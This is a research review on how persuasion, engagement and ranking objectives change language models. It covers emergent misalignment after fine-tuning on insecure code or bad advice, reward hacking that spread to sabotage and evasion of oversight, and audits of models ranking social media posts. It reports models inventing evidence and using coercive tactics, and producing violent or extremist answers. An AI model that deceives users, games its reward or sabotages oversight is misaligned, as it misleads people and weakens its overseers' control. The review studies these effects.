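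The researchers also tested the models on two tasks without further training: persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to follow nutrition advice. Invented claims increased in both, and more than doubled for the 8-billion-weight model. The effect therefore extended to new subjects, although both tasks still involved persuasion.

Some of the invented claims may have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies. When the researchers asked the models whether these claims were true, later versions accepted the same claims more often than earlier versions. Extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting invented claims, but they used about as many misleading or coercive tactics as before.

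Penalizing misleading or coercive tactics worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of tactic used, so an invented witness that raised the juror's belief by 0.2 would lower the total reward by 0.1. The penalty cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. Models that first learned from honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini achieved a better balance. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training for persuasion continued.

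A single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both played the juror and counted the tactics, so its quirks could have affected both the reward and the measurement.

### Evidence from real people

Companies already train models on how real audiences respond. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta used click records to train a model that writes advertisements. Advertisers who used this model had a click-through rate 6.7 per cent higher than those who used a model trained to imitate selected ads. Click-through rate does not measure accuracy. Meta could check whether the ads became less accurate by comparing both models' ads with the advertisers' original text.

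*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand et al., 2026) measured how far 835 people changed their minds after reading texts on ten political and social issues. Fine-tuning a model on persuasive arguments increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03. That stage used a learning rate at least ten times lower, which may be why it had so little effect. All the trained models had first learned from conspiracy websites. The experiment did not measure accuracy.

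In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy in experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With two open Llama models, of 8 billion and 405 billion weights, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. El and Zou's trade-off therefore also appears with real people, though the loss of accuracy was small. The selection did not change the weights of the model writing the replies, so that model would return to its earlier behaviour if the developers switched the selection off.

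Fine-tuning the same Llama models on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but did not significantly increase persuasion. Training on successful examples therefore does not always make a model less truthful, perhaps because the effect depends on what the examples contain.

False claims may also be a side effect of making a model more persuasive, rather than the reason it persuades. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, but the methods that increased the number of claims often made them less accurate. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

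A language model's effect on people's opinions can last even when the model has not changed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

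## Whether narrow training changes values on unrelated tasks

Researchers tested most of the models trained for votes or approval on tasks much like the training task. A harder test is to train a model on a narrow task and then ask it about something else. The best-known experiments of this kind involve insecure computer code and cheating on programming tasks. These experiments did not use a ranking objective, so they are evidence about ranking only by analogy.

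### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model was then asked ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

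The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original experiment found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that its researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is a better estimate of how far the effect spreads.

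Two control datasets did not produce the effect. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users had a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching a security class. The second control is more informative because the model learned to write the same code as in the original experiment. Betley and colleagues suggested that a harmless assistant might write insecure code for a teacher, whereas slipping it to someone who hadn't asked for it implies bad intentions.

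That explanation matters for ranking because a model asked which of two posts got more clicks can learn to give the factual answer without treating clicks as important. Asking it which post is better, with clicks deciding the right answer, might teach it something broader. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the second control with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but 7.1 per cent when they worded the questions like the teaching requests. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3 per cent.

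### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They had each model complete 240 sentences, one of which began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down and shooting them.

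A model counted as emergently misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. This comparison controls for the general loss of safety that even harmless fine-tuning can cause. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one.

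The models usually learned the coding task before their other behaviour changed. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40, when it was still no more misaligned than its control. In five of the seven runs where the model became misaligned, stopping training early would have prevented this while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model learned about the task.

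Both models with a consistent effect had more than 200 billion weights, but smaller models can be affected too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 6.9 billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. Each dataset made all four broadly misaligned. The kind of data therefore seems to matter as well as model size.

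Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found that bad advice had a stronger effect than insecure code. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not.

They then trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. This also caused misalignment, even though the model got only a score for each answer and had no examples of bad answers to copy. The experiment shows that scores alone can be enough to change behaviour on other tasks. An assistant trained with a reward model also gets its feedback as scores.

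### A possible mechanism

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active on text by morally questionable characters, and it became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them, so the feature helps cause the misalignment.

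One explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many characters, some of whom are more likely than others to give bad advice. Training on bad advice makes those characters more prominent because this lowers the training loss, but it also brings in the rest of their behaviour.

Training on engagement could work in the same way if it strengthened a character such as a tabloid editor, who would also give sensational answers to questions unrelated to ranking. But a model could lower its loss just as well by learning which headlines attract clicks, with no change in the character it plays. Emergent misalignment shows that the first outcome is possible for some narrow tasks, but not which outcome is more likely for ranking.

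### Cheating on programming tasks

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring to get a high score, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. As in engagement ranking, the score is only a proxy for the intended goal.

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning could lead to misaligned behaviour on other tasks, including sabotage. Telling the model during training that hacking was allowed greatly reduced this effect. The technique, called inoculation prompting, relies on the same idea as the teaching requests: cheating with permission doesn't imply bad intentions. After ordinary training on human preferences, some misalignment remained, but only in certain contexts.

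OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems and found no misaligned answers on their main set of questions. But the models became more deceptive, made up more facts and sabotaged oversight more often.

The analogy with ranking is also limited here because a model that cheats on a programming test plainly violates the intent of its instructions, while a feed that promotes posts with many replies does exactly what its formula rewards. Nothing in the feed's training data marks this as cheating. If the apparent intention behind a behaviour determines how far it spreads, the effects of training on ordinary engagement data might spread less than those of reward hacking.

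### When a model's opinions change

Some studies use training data closer to what developers normally use. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At each checkpoint, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. These stances are only a rough guide to values, since two people can oppose the same policy for different reasons.

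Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older version of ChatGPT, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed neutrality but raised support by 0.15. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions in general, so the change in opinions was a side effect.

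Preference training with two standard datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although some are not that small. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with reinforcement learning from a reward model and by 0.27 with SimPO, a method that learns directly from ranked pairs. With direct preference optimisation, it rose by 0.01.

The researchers suspected that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets were too similar in stance to teach the model either side. To test this, they had a language model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were preferred, direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 0.53 in the smallest Llama model. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. SimPO raised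 support by 0.15. Reinforcement learning had almost no effect, probably because of its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening that penalty increased the effect.

Training a model to rank can therefore change its stated opinions a great deal if the ranked pairs differ in opinion. Those pairs taught the opinions directly, so the change is not evidence of a side effect. An engagement ranker would learn opinions this way only if posts expressing one opinion reliably attracted more clicks. The results suggest that the strength of the effect would then depend heavily on the training method.

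### Teaching one value at a time

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used ranked pairs of answers to teach models 15 traits, which they call values. They started with four public preference datasets and had a language model list the values each answer expressed. For each value, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it, swapping the labels where necessary to make that answer the preferred one. They then trained eight open models with direct preference optimisation.

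Teaching models one value often increased their expression of others. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and models trained for justice expressed fairness. Training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law made models refuse harmful requests more often. Models trained for creativity refused them less often than models trained for violence or deception. Training for each of the 15 values made models more empathetic and validating in conversation. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so forgetting is unlikely to explain these effects.

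But much of these side effects may come from the prompt. Arora and colleagues measured refusals and conversational style in models that had been both trained and instructed to express the value. They compared these with the original model without the instruction, so the comparison cannot show whether the changed weights caused the side effects. The instruction had a much larger effect than training on how often the instruction-tuned Mistral model expressed the target value. Averaged over the 15 values, the model expressed it in 2.8 per cent of its texts before training and 4.5 per cent after, both without the instruction. The figure was 42.9 per cent with the instruction alone and 48.8 per cent with both.

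One of the 15 values was engagement, meaning that an answer tries to involve the user, for instance by asking a follow-up question. It is therefore only loosely related to clicks. It was also one of the hardest values to teach. At the usual setting, even models given both the training and the instruction expressed it in only 2.2 per cent of their texts. These results are therefore weak evidence of what successful engagement training would do.

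An attempt to predict these changes in several open models by inspecting the training data was inconclusive. The predictions were generally better than chance, but many values rose or fell together with a model's willingness to refuse, so a method could score well by detecting only that change. Selecting half of a dataset could also make the predictions worse. For now, researchers have to train a model on a dataset and test it to find out how the dataset affects its values.

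### Helpfulness and compassion for animals

Narrow training can also weaken a value that a model learned earlier. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, already trained on 3,000 machine-written texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 examples of programming. They trained two more copies by reinforcement learning, one for each subject, each with 1,500 prompts and a reward model for its subject.

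The compassion test asks practical questions that affect animals, such as how to deal with wild horses damaging a farm. A language model scores whether the answer takes the animals' interests into account. The table gives scores in English as percentages.

| Test and training method | Before | After helpfulness training | After coding training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion, supervised fine-tuning | 60.2 | 35.7 | 65.2 |
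| Compassion, reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 15.4 | 30.3 |
| Control questions, supervised fine-tuning | 56 | 22 | 78 |
| General moral reasoning, supervised fine-tuning | 58.0 | 46.4 | 71.9 |

Supervised training on helpfulness clearly lowered compassion, while the small rise after coding training could be due to chance. The difference also appeared in other languages, even though all the fine-tuning data were in English. Seawell and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both involve advice and judgement, whereas coding is a separate skill.

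Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation, which is that helpfulness training made that copy worse at answering questions in general. Its scores on the control questions, shown in the third row, fell by more than half. Its training data came from Dolly, a collection with known errors and poorly written answers. The study also didn't train a copy on a third subject, such as mathematics, so we can't tell whether helpfulness training is unusually harmful or coding unusually harmless. The moral reasoning result is unstable, because the gap between the two copies fell from 25.5 points to 2.8 in another run with 67 English scenarios.

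Reinforcement learning is the training in this study closest to a ranking objective, since reward models learn from ranked answers. Both copies became much less compassionate, even the one trained on programming. But the copies had different reward models as well as different subjects, and no copy was trained for equally long on a reward unrelated to preferences. The drop could therefore come from the preferences, the subject or reinforcement learning itself.

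It is also uncertain how much compassion remained after the helpfulness training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a score of 10.2 per cent on this benchmark for Llama 3.1 8B without compassion training. If that figure is comparable, supervised helpfulness training removed about half of the original gain, and reinforcement learning on helpfulness removed about nine-tenths. The figure may not be comparable, because a model without instruction training can also score badly by failing to answer the question.

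### When training continues on ordinary data

A little further training can nearly eliminate emergent misalignment, though it may not fully remove the narrow behaviour the model first learned. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. The same number of training steps on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5 per cent. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

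Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *An Emergent Mirage* how such a quick recovery can mislead. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The misalignment fell sharply after only 40 safe examples and did not return in the third stage. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model became misaligned again when they trained it on risky advice again. The model may have been responding partly to answer length.

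A bias can also survive further training without showing up on a standard test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, a very small share were still misaligned (0.41 per cent, or roughly ten in 2,400). The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

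Mixing in ordinary data from the start hid much more of the misalignment. When insecure code made up 90 per cent of the examples and ordinary conversations the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the usual questions but 25 per cent of the time with the coding prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

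These results are directly relevant to a general assistant that also learns to rank. Developers would mix the ranking data with many other tasks, so a bias learned from ranking might appear only when a conversation mentions feeds, headlines or audiences.

Tice and colleagues provide the best evidence that an early tendency can survive long periods of further training. They pretrained language models from scratch, and documents about AI systems behaving well made up about 1 per cent of one model's data. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9 per cent of the time. The extra documents covered the situations in these questions, but on questions about situations they didn't cover, the rate still fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

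Both models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the rates were 34 and 9 per cent. Further training on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions left the rates roughly unchanged. This counts against the idea that models always drift back to what pretraining taught them when they train on something new. Pretraining was expensive, so the researchers ran it only once per version, but the gap between the two rates is large.

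The same early training gave no reliable protection against emergent misalignment. The model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI systems still gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on bad advice, and no pretraining version consistently did better than the others. A tendency can therefore persist through a large amount of neutral training but be overridden by a small amount of opposing training.

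Later training can reverse an early bias. Tice and colleagues gave another model extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. On questions that the documents covered, this model chose the misaligned action slightly more often than the ordinary model before post-training, but less often after both had received identical post-training. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If so, a bias measured immediately after training to rank may not predict well how the finished assistant behaves.

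In the two-feature example, a bias survives when the new data never involve it. The programming and multiple-choice data fit this pattern, and so does the compassion that survived supervised training on code. The health advice does not fit, because it suppressed the misalignment despite having no obvious connection with insecure code. The explanation based on characters could account for this, since correct health advice is also evidence of a well-meaning assistant. The subject of the new data may therefore matter less than the kind of assistant that would have written them.

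### A direct test with a ranking objective

To test whether ranking does the same, researchers need a model trained to rank, an equally fine-tuned control and tasks unrelated to ranking. They could follow the design of the comparison between secure and insecure code, training copies of one assistant on the same pairs of real posts, with the same number of steps and the same settings, and changing only which post counts as the right answer.

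| Copy | Post it learns to choose | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The one that attracted more replies | The objective under test |
| Reversed | The one that attracted fewer replies | Shows whether the direction of the ranking matters |
| Neutral | The one whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet | Shows what learning to rank does by itself |

The neutral copy needs to be trained on labels that follow a rule it can learn. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so training on them might change the model's weights in a different way, and that could account for any later difference.

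The researchers would then give all three copies, and the original assistant, tasks that involve no ranking. For example, they could ask for advice on how to tell a family about a medical diagnosis and count how often the answer puts drama above accuracy. If the original did so 10 per cent of the time, the neutral copy 14 per cent and the engagement copy 16 per cent, fine-tuning itself would account for 4 points of the engagement copy's 6-point increase and the objective for 2. Comparing the engagement copy only with the original would therefore overstate the objective's effect. Detecting a 2-point difference reliably would take about 5,000 independent answers from each copy, along with repeated training runs.

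Experiments should also vary the wording of the training prompt. One set of model copies could be asked to predict which post attracted more replies, and another to choose the more important post, with the same answers counted as correct for both. If only the second set changed on unrelated tasks, that would support the idea that a model generalises from what the task implies about the assistant's aims.

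The tests should include prompts with and without reminders of the training, such as a mention of a social media feed, because a bias may appear only when the reminder is present. They should also cover several checkpoints, since Schreiber and Goldstein's models changed only after they had nearly mastered their task, and a commercial ranker keeps training long after that point.

To test whether the bias lasts, the researchers could train every copy further on ordinary conversations with answers about as long as the copies' own. If the gap between the engagement and neutral copies closed, the bias would have been real but temporary. If the gap remained, even after training on conversations that favour accuracy over drama, the engagement objective would have had a lasting effect on the model's behaviour outside ranking.

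## What language models choose when asked to rank posts or summarise texts

Researchers can also test a finished model without training it further. They ask it to pick from a set of items and compare what it picks with what it leaves out. This kind of audit measures the model's defaults, the choices it makes when its instructions leave several options open.

### Where platforms use language models

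A language model's default choices matter more if platforms let it decide what people see. In October 2025, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that the Grok language model would take over the platform's entire ranking system and process more than 100 million posts a day, as Pagan, Barrie and colleagues describe in *Polarization by Default* (2026).

Grok has a more limited role in the code X has released since then. According to X's documentation of May 2026, the feed's ranker adapts the neural network of Grok-1, an early version of Grok. It predicts engagement, as LinkedIn's does, and gets no written instructions about what to favour. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, lists this code as the algorithm that powers the feed. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk has since said that X is developing models that better predict viewing time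 and whether people finish reading a post, which are both still forms of engagement.

Mick reports that a Grok-based check labels posts that push people to reply, and that X looks up these labels for the 200 leading candidate posts when it builds a feed. Grok's default criteria for such posts could therefore also affect which posts people see.

Bluesky, a rival social network, has tried a different approach with an app called Attie. Users describe the posts they want and a coding agent builds the feed, according to a blog post by Bluesky's Jay Graber quoted in heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*. The app is optional, runs on Anthropic's Claude, and was invitation-only when it launched in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). One sample request asks for electronic music from people in the user's network. The request leaves the order of the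 matching posts open, so the agent has to supply a rule. If it writes code that puts the newest first, Claude never compares the posts.

Neither X nor Bluesky describes using a language model to read a list of posts and pick the best. The audits test models on that task, so they show how a model would choose posts if used this way, but not what users of either platform now see.

### Ten posts out of a hundred

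Pagan and colleagues collected 5,000 posts each from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, they showed a model 100 randomly chosen posts and asked it to pick the top ten. The model saw only the first 200 characters of each post, without the author's name or like count. They tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash around the end of 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three.

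Each prompt began with one of six instructions. Five asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, attract engagement, inform people or start a debate. The sixth, which the researchers call neutral, was just "Rank these posts." Each of the 54 combinations of three models, three platforms and six instructions had 100 trials. Across all trials, the models were given 540,000 posts and selected 54,000, although the abstract gives the number of selections as 540,000.

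The selected posts were more polarised than the pool they came from, on a scale from 0 to 1. The neutral prompt raised the average score by 0.208, and only the debate prompt raised it more, by 0.231. Asking for engagement raised it by 0.157 and asking for informative posts by 0.149. According to the abstract, polarisation rose in every configuration, but the detailed results include a few small decreases.

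The neutral prompt left more to the model than the others, but it still gave a criterion, because all six prompts ended by asking for a ranking "from most to least relevant". Relevance normally means relevance to somebody's question, and here there was no question and no reader. A model has to guess which posts count as relevant, and those about public affairs are a reasonable guess.

The toxicity of the selected posts depended much more on the instruction. With the engagement prompt, Claude's selections were more toxic than the pool by 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini's by 0.120 and GPT-4o Mini's by 0.028. With the prompt for informative posts, all three models selected posts less toxic than the pool, by 0.055 to 0.103. These differences are large, since the average toxicity of the three pools was only 0.08 to 0.19. The engagement prompt also produced the selections with the most negative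 tone.

A model that picks toxic posts under the engagement prompt may be predicting engagement accurately, since rude posts may well attract more comments. Pagan and colleagues do not compare the selections with the engagement the posts received, so their audit can't distinguish accurate prediction from a preference for toxic posts.

### How large the effect is

To compare features measured in different units, the audit converts each difference into R², the share of the variation in a feature that goes with whether a post was selected. It runs from 0 to 1. For a numerical feature, the calculation is

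d = (average of selected posts − average of pool) ÷ standard deviation

R² = d² ÷ (d² + 4)

On Twitter/X, the average rise in the polarisation score was 0.199 and the standard deviation was 0.41. That makes d about 0.49 and R² about 0.056.

Averaged over all 54 combinations, polarisation had the highest R² of the 13 features, at 0.055, followed by topic at 0.023 and toxicity at 0.017. These values are small, so other factors must account for most of the difference between selected posts and the rest. But a small R² can still mean a visible change in a feed. On Twitter/X, the average polarisation score was 0.45 in the pool and about 0.65 in the selections.

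The score rose by 0.103 on Reddit and 0.095 on Bluesky, less than on Twitter/X. The pools on Reddit and Bluesky already averaged 0.82 and 0.80, so the score could rise by at most 0.18 and 0.20. The increases were about half of the maximum possible on those platforms and a little over a third on Twitter/X.

### Polarised posts or news posts

The polarisation score may largely measure whether a post is about the news. Pagan and colleagues cite the same topic classifier for tweets as the source of both the score and the topic labels. On Twitter/X, the average score was 0.45 and 44.6 per cent of posts were about news and social concerns. The figures were 0.80 and 77.5 per cent on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82.3 per cent on Reddit. They would match about this closely if the score were just the classifier's confidence that a post was about the news.

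They also move together when the prompt changes. The last column of the table averages the changes on the three platforms.

| Prompt asks for | Change in polarisation score | Change in share of news posts |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | +0.231 | +24.6 points |
| Ranking only (neutral) | +0.208 | +22.1 points |
| Engagement | +0.157 | +17.3 points |
| Information | +0.149 | +12.9 points |

A calm announcement of a rail strike might therefore score as high as an attack on a political party. The audit would be more convincing if it compared selected and rejected posts within the news category, or used human ratings of how divisive the posts were. It gives good evidence that these models favour news, but much weaker evidence that they favour polarising posts. This problem doesn't affect the toxicity results, which come from a separate tool.

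### Whose posts the models pick

A model's preference for a topic also affects whose posts people see. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, race, gender, politics and five other characteristics in a survey. In the earlier audit, two language models had instead guessed authors' characteristics from their posts and profiles, so the same associations could have influenced both the guesses and the rankings.

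The researchers kept the six prompts, replaced Gemini 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and dropped the polarisation score. They divided the posts into 100 fixed groups of 100 and gave every model the same groups. They also varied the information they gave the model, starting with only the text. Other versions added the author's follower count, the post's likes and reposts, or both, and the last version added the survey answers as well.

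With the neutral prompt and only the text of each post, the share of posts about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among selected posts than among rejected ones. Across the six prompts, selected posts were also 14 to 40 characters longer on average, and the average post in the pool had 92 characters. Selected posts tended to be more negative and opinionated, and were less likely to mention another user. The average R² was 0.044 for topic, 0.029 for length and no more than 0.004 for any characteristic of the author. The study's formula for R² accounts for only a tenth of the posts being selected, which gives lower values. Under this formula, the gap behind the earlier audit's 0.055 would give about 0.02.

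The models' preference for news is enough to create a gap in selection rates between age groups. News posts made up 34.7 per cent of the pool, so the 27.6-point difference implies that the models picked about 17 per cent of news posts and 6 per cent of the others. News accounted for 48.7 per cent of posts by authors aged 65 and over, but only 15.3 per cent of posts by those aged 18 to 24. If age affected selection only through topic, the models would pick 11.5 per cent of the older group's posts and 7.9 per cent of the younger group's, even with no information about age.

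Averaged over all the prompts, authors aged 65 and over wrote a larger share of the selected posts than of the rejected ones, by 3.5 percentage points. Authors aged 25 to 34 wrote a smaller share of the selected posts, by 2.7 points. Black authors' share was also smaller with all three models, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Claude and Gemini favoured posts by men, and GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured posts by women.

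The two audits differ on political bias. In the earlier one, left-leaning authors gained 9.0 percentage points and right-leaning authors lost 4.2, compared with their shares of the pool. Right-leaning authors started with 43.4 per cent of the posts and left-leaning authors with 17.9, so after those changes the right would still be ahead by about 39 per cent to 27. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues nonetheless say that the change inverts the pool's political make-up. In the survey-based study, the left gained 3.8 points and the right 2.6, while centrists lost 4.9. One possible reason is that people with strong views write more about public affairs. These results are poor evidence of a simple preference for the left, although the left's advantage in the survey data persisted after the researchers controlled for content.

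Those controls, which included topic, length and tone, reduced the typical association between a group and selection by about a third, and 25 of the 78 statistically significant associations stopped being significant. The remaining associations could come from features of language that the researchers didn't measure, or from the models recognising groups of authors by how they write. When asked to infer an author's race from a post, Claude was right 79 per cent of the time, but always answering "White" would have been just as accurate. It recognised only 17 per cent of the Black authors. A model could still respond to how a group writes without being able to name the group.

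Giving the models each author's characteristics changed little once they had the text and the engagement figures. Including the engagement figures had a larger effect, raising the average number of likes on selected posts from 2.8 to 7.8 and widening most of the existing gaps between groups. Likes partly reflect earlier rankings, so a platform's old ranking can influence a language model through the numbers in the prompt, even if the model has never trained on the platform's data.

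### What a ten-word summary keeps

Summarising involves a similar choice, because a short summary has to leave out most of the text. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 13 models summarised the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers assumed that as space shrinks, a model first drops what it treats as least important, so they considered information that remained in a ten-word summary highly salient.

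The documents were abstracts of medical trials, sections of papers on astrophysics and language technology, and transcripts of meetings. For each type, GPT-4o listed questions that such documents usually answer, such as which treatment a trial tested. A second model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into claims. A third model checked which claims the summary supported. If an answer contains six claims and a 20-word summary supports three of them, the question scores 0.5 at that length.

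Even the ten-word trial summaries included the focus of the study and the condition being treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How often a topic came up across the documents did not predict whether the models kept it. Only 26 per cent of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the models consistently included those effects when summarising these abstracts.

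Each model was consistent across repeated summaries. Krippendorff's alpha for agreement over individual claims, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was about 0.80 on the medical trials and about 0.75 on the other documents. Different models also made broadly similar choices, and models from the same family did not consistently agree more with each other than with the rest. Newer and larger models agreed more closely with GPT-4o Mini.

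The models matched people much less well. Eighteen experts rated how important each question was, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.24 with what the models' summaries covered. Summaries made of randomly chosen text reached 0.22. Part of the reason is that the experts often disagreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.60 on meetings but only 0.16 on astrophysics. The comparison also used the 200-word summaries, because they matched the experts best. The average trial abstract had only 290 words, so the models didn't have to leave much out. The experts also rated questions rather than writing summaries, and what people call important may differ from what they would keep in one.

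The models' stated priorities were a poor guide to how they summarised. When they rated the same questions, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.33 with their summaries, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o Mini. The ratings were also unstable, with an average correlation of 0.45 across five repeats, compared with 0.98 for the summaries.

In one example, all three doctors rated a trial's significant statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance. The model rating was 4.0, but the results' coverage in the summaries scored only 2.5 on the same scale. A language model's ratings of importance can therefore differ from what it includes when summarising the same documents. Stronger models gave more consistent ratings, and those ratings matched their summaries better. The newest model in the study dates from August 2024, so current models may do better.

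### Why audits cannot identify the cause

These audits meet none of the three tests of an imprint, because they examine only fully trained models and have no earlier versions for comparison. At least three things could explain the preference for news and longer posts.

Pretraining could lead models to favour posts about public affairs. News sites publish many lists of top stories, and a model that has read them may associate words such as "relevant" and "top" with that subject. Preference training could also lead models to favour longer posts. Reward models tend to overvalue long answers, and an assistant trained on their scores might carry that preference over to posts written by other people. But longer posts usually contain more information, so a model might favour them without this training.

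The third possible explanation is the prompt, which clearly affects which posts models choose. In the survey-based study, topic had an R² of 0.114 when the prompt asked for posts that would start a debate and 0.010 when it asked for popular ones. The prompt also reversed some preferences. GPT-4o Mini favoured women's posts by about 7 points when asked for popular or engaging posts, and men's by 7.3 points when asked for posts that would start a debate. The model's weights were the same each time, but they determine how it interprets each prompt, so the prompt and the training are not fully separate explanations.

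Pagan, Barrie and colleagues argue that because the models saw only text, any bias must reflect patterns from pretraining and alignment. This explanation doesn't separate pretraining from alignment, the two stages that matter most here. They also suggest that the three companies' models are similar probably because their training data is similar. However, the companies may also use similar preference training, and all three models received identical prompts.

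### Comparing a model before and after preference training

Some developers publish a base model, which has had only pretraining, along with versions saved after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. Running the same audit on each version would show when a preference appears.

Base models often fail to follow an instruction such as "return the top ten numbers", so the comparison needs a simpler format. Researchers could show two posts of equal length, one about the news and one about daily life, and compare the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token. As in the proposed test with pairs of books, they would vary the order and include pairs with an obvious answer, such as a real post and a gibberish one, to detect guessing.

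Suppose the base model chose the news post in 52 per cent of pairs, the fine-tuned version in 55 per cent and the final version in 70 per cent. Most of the preference would then have come from preference training. If all three versions chose it in 70 per cent of pairs, pretraining would better explain the preference. Testing several prompts would show whether later training had changed a general preference or only how the model interpreted words such as "relevant".

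Even a clear jump at the last stage would not prove that ranked comparisons caused it, because that stage also adds new text and changes the weights further. To check, researchers would need to train a second copy with the labels swapped, as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy.

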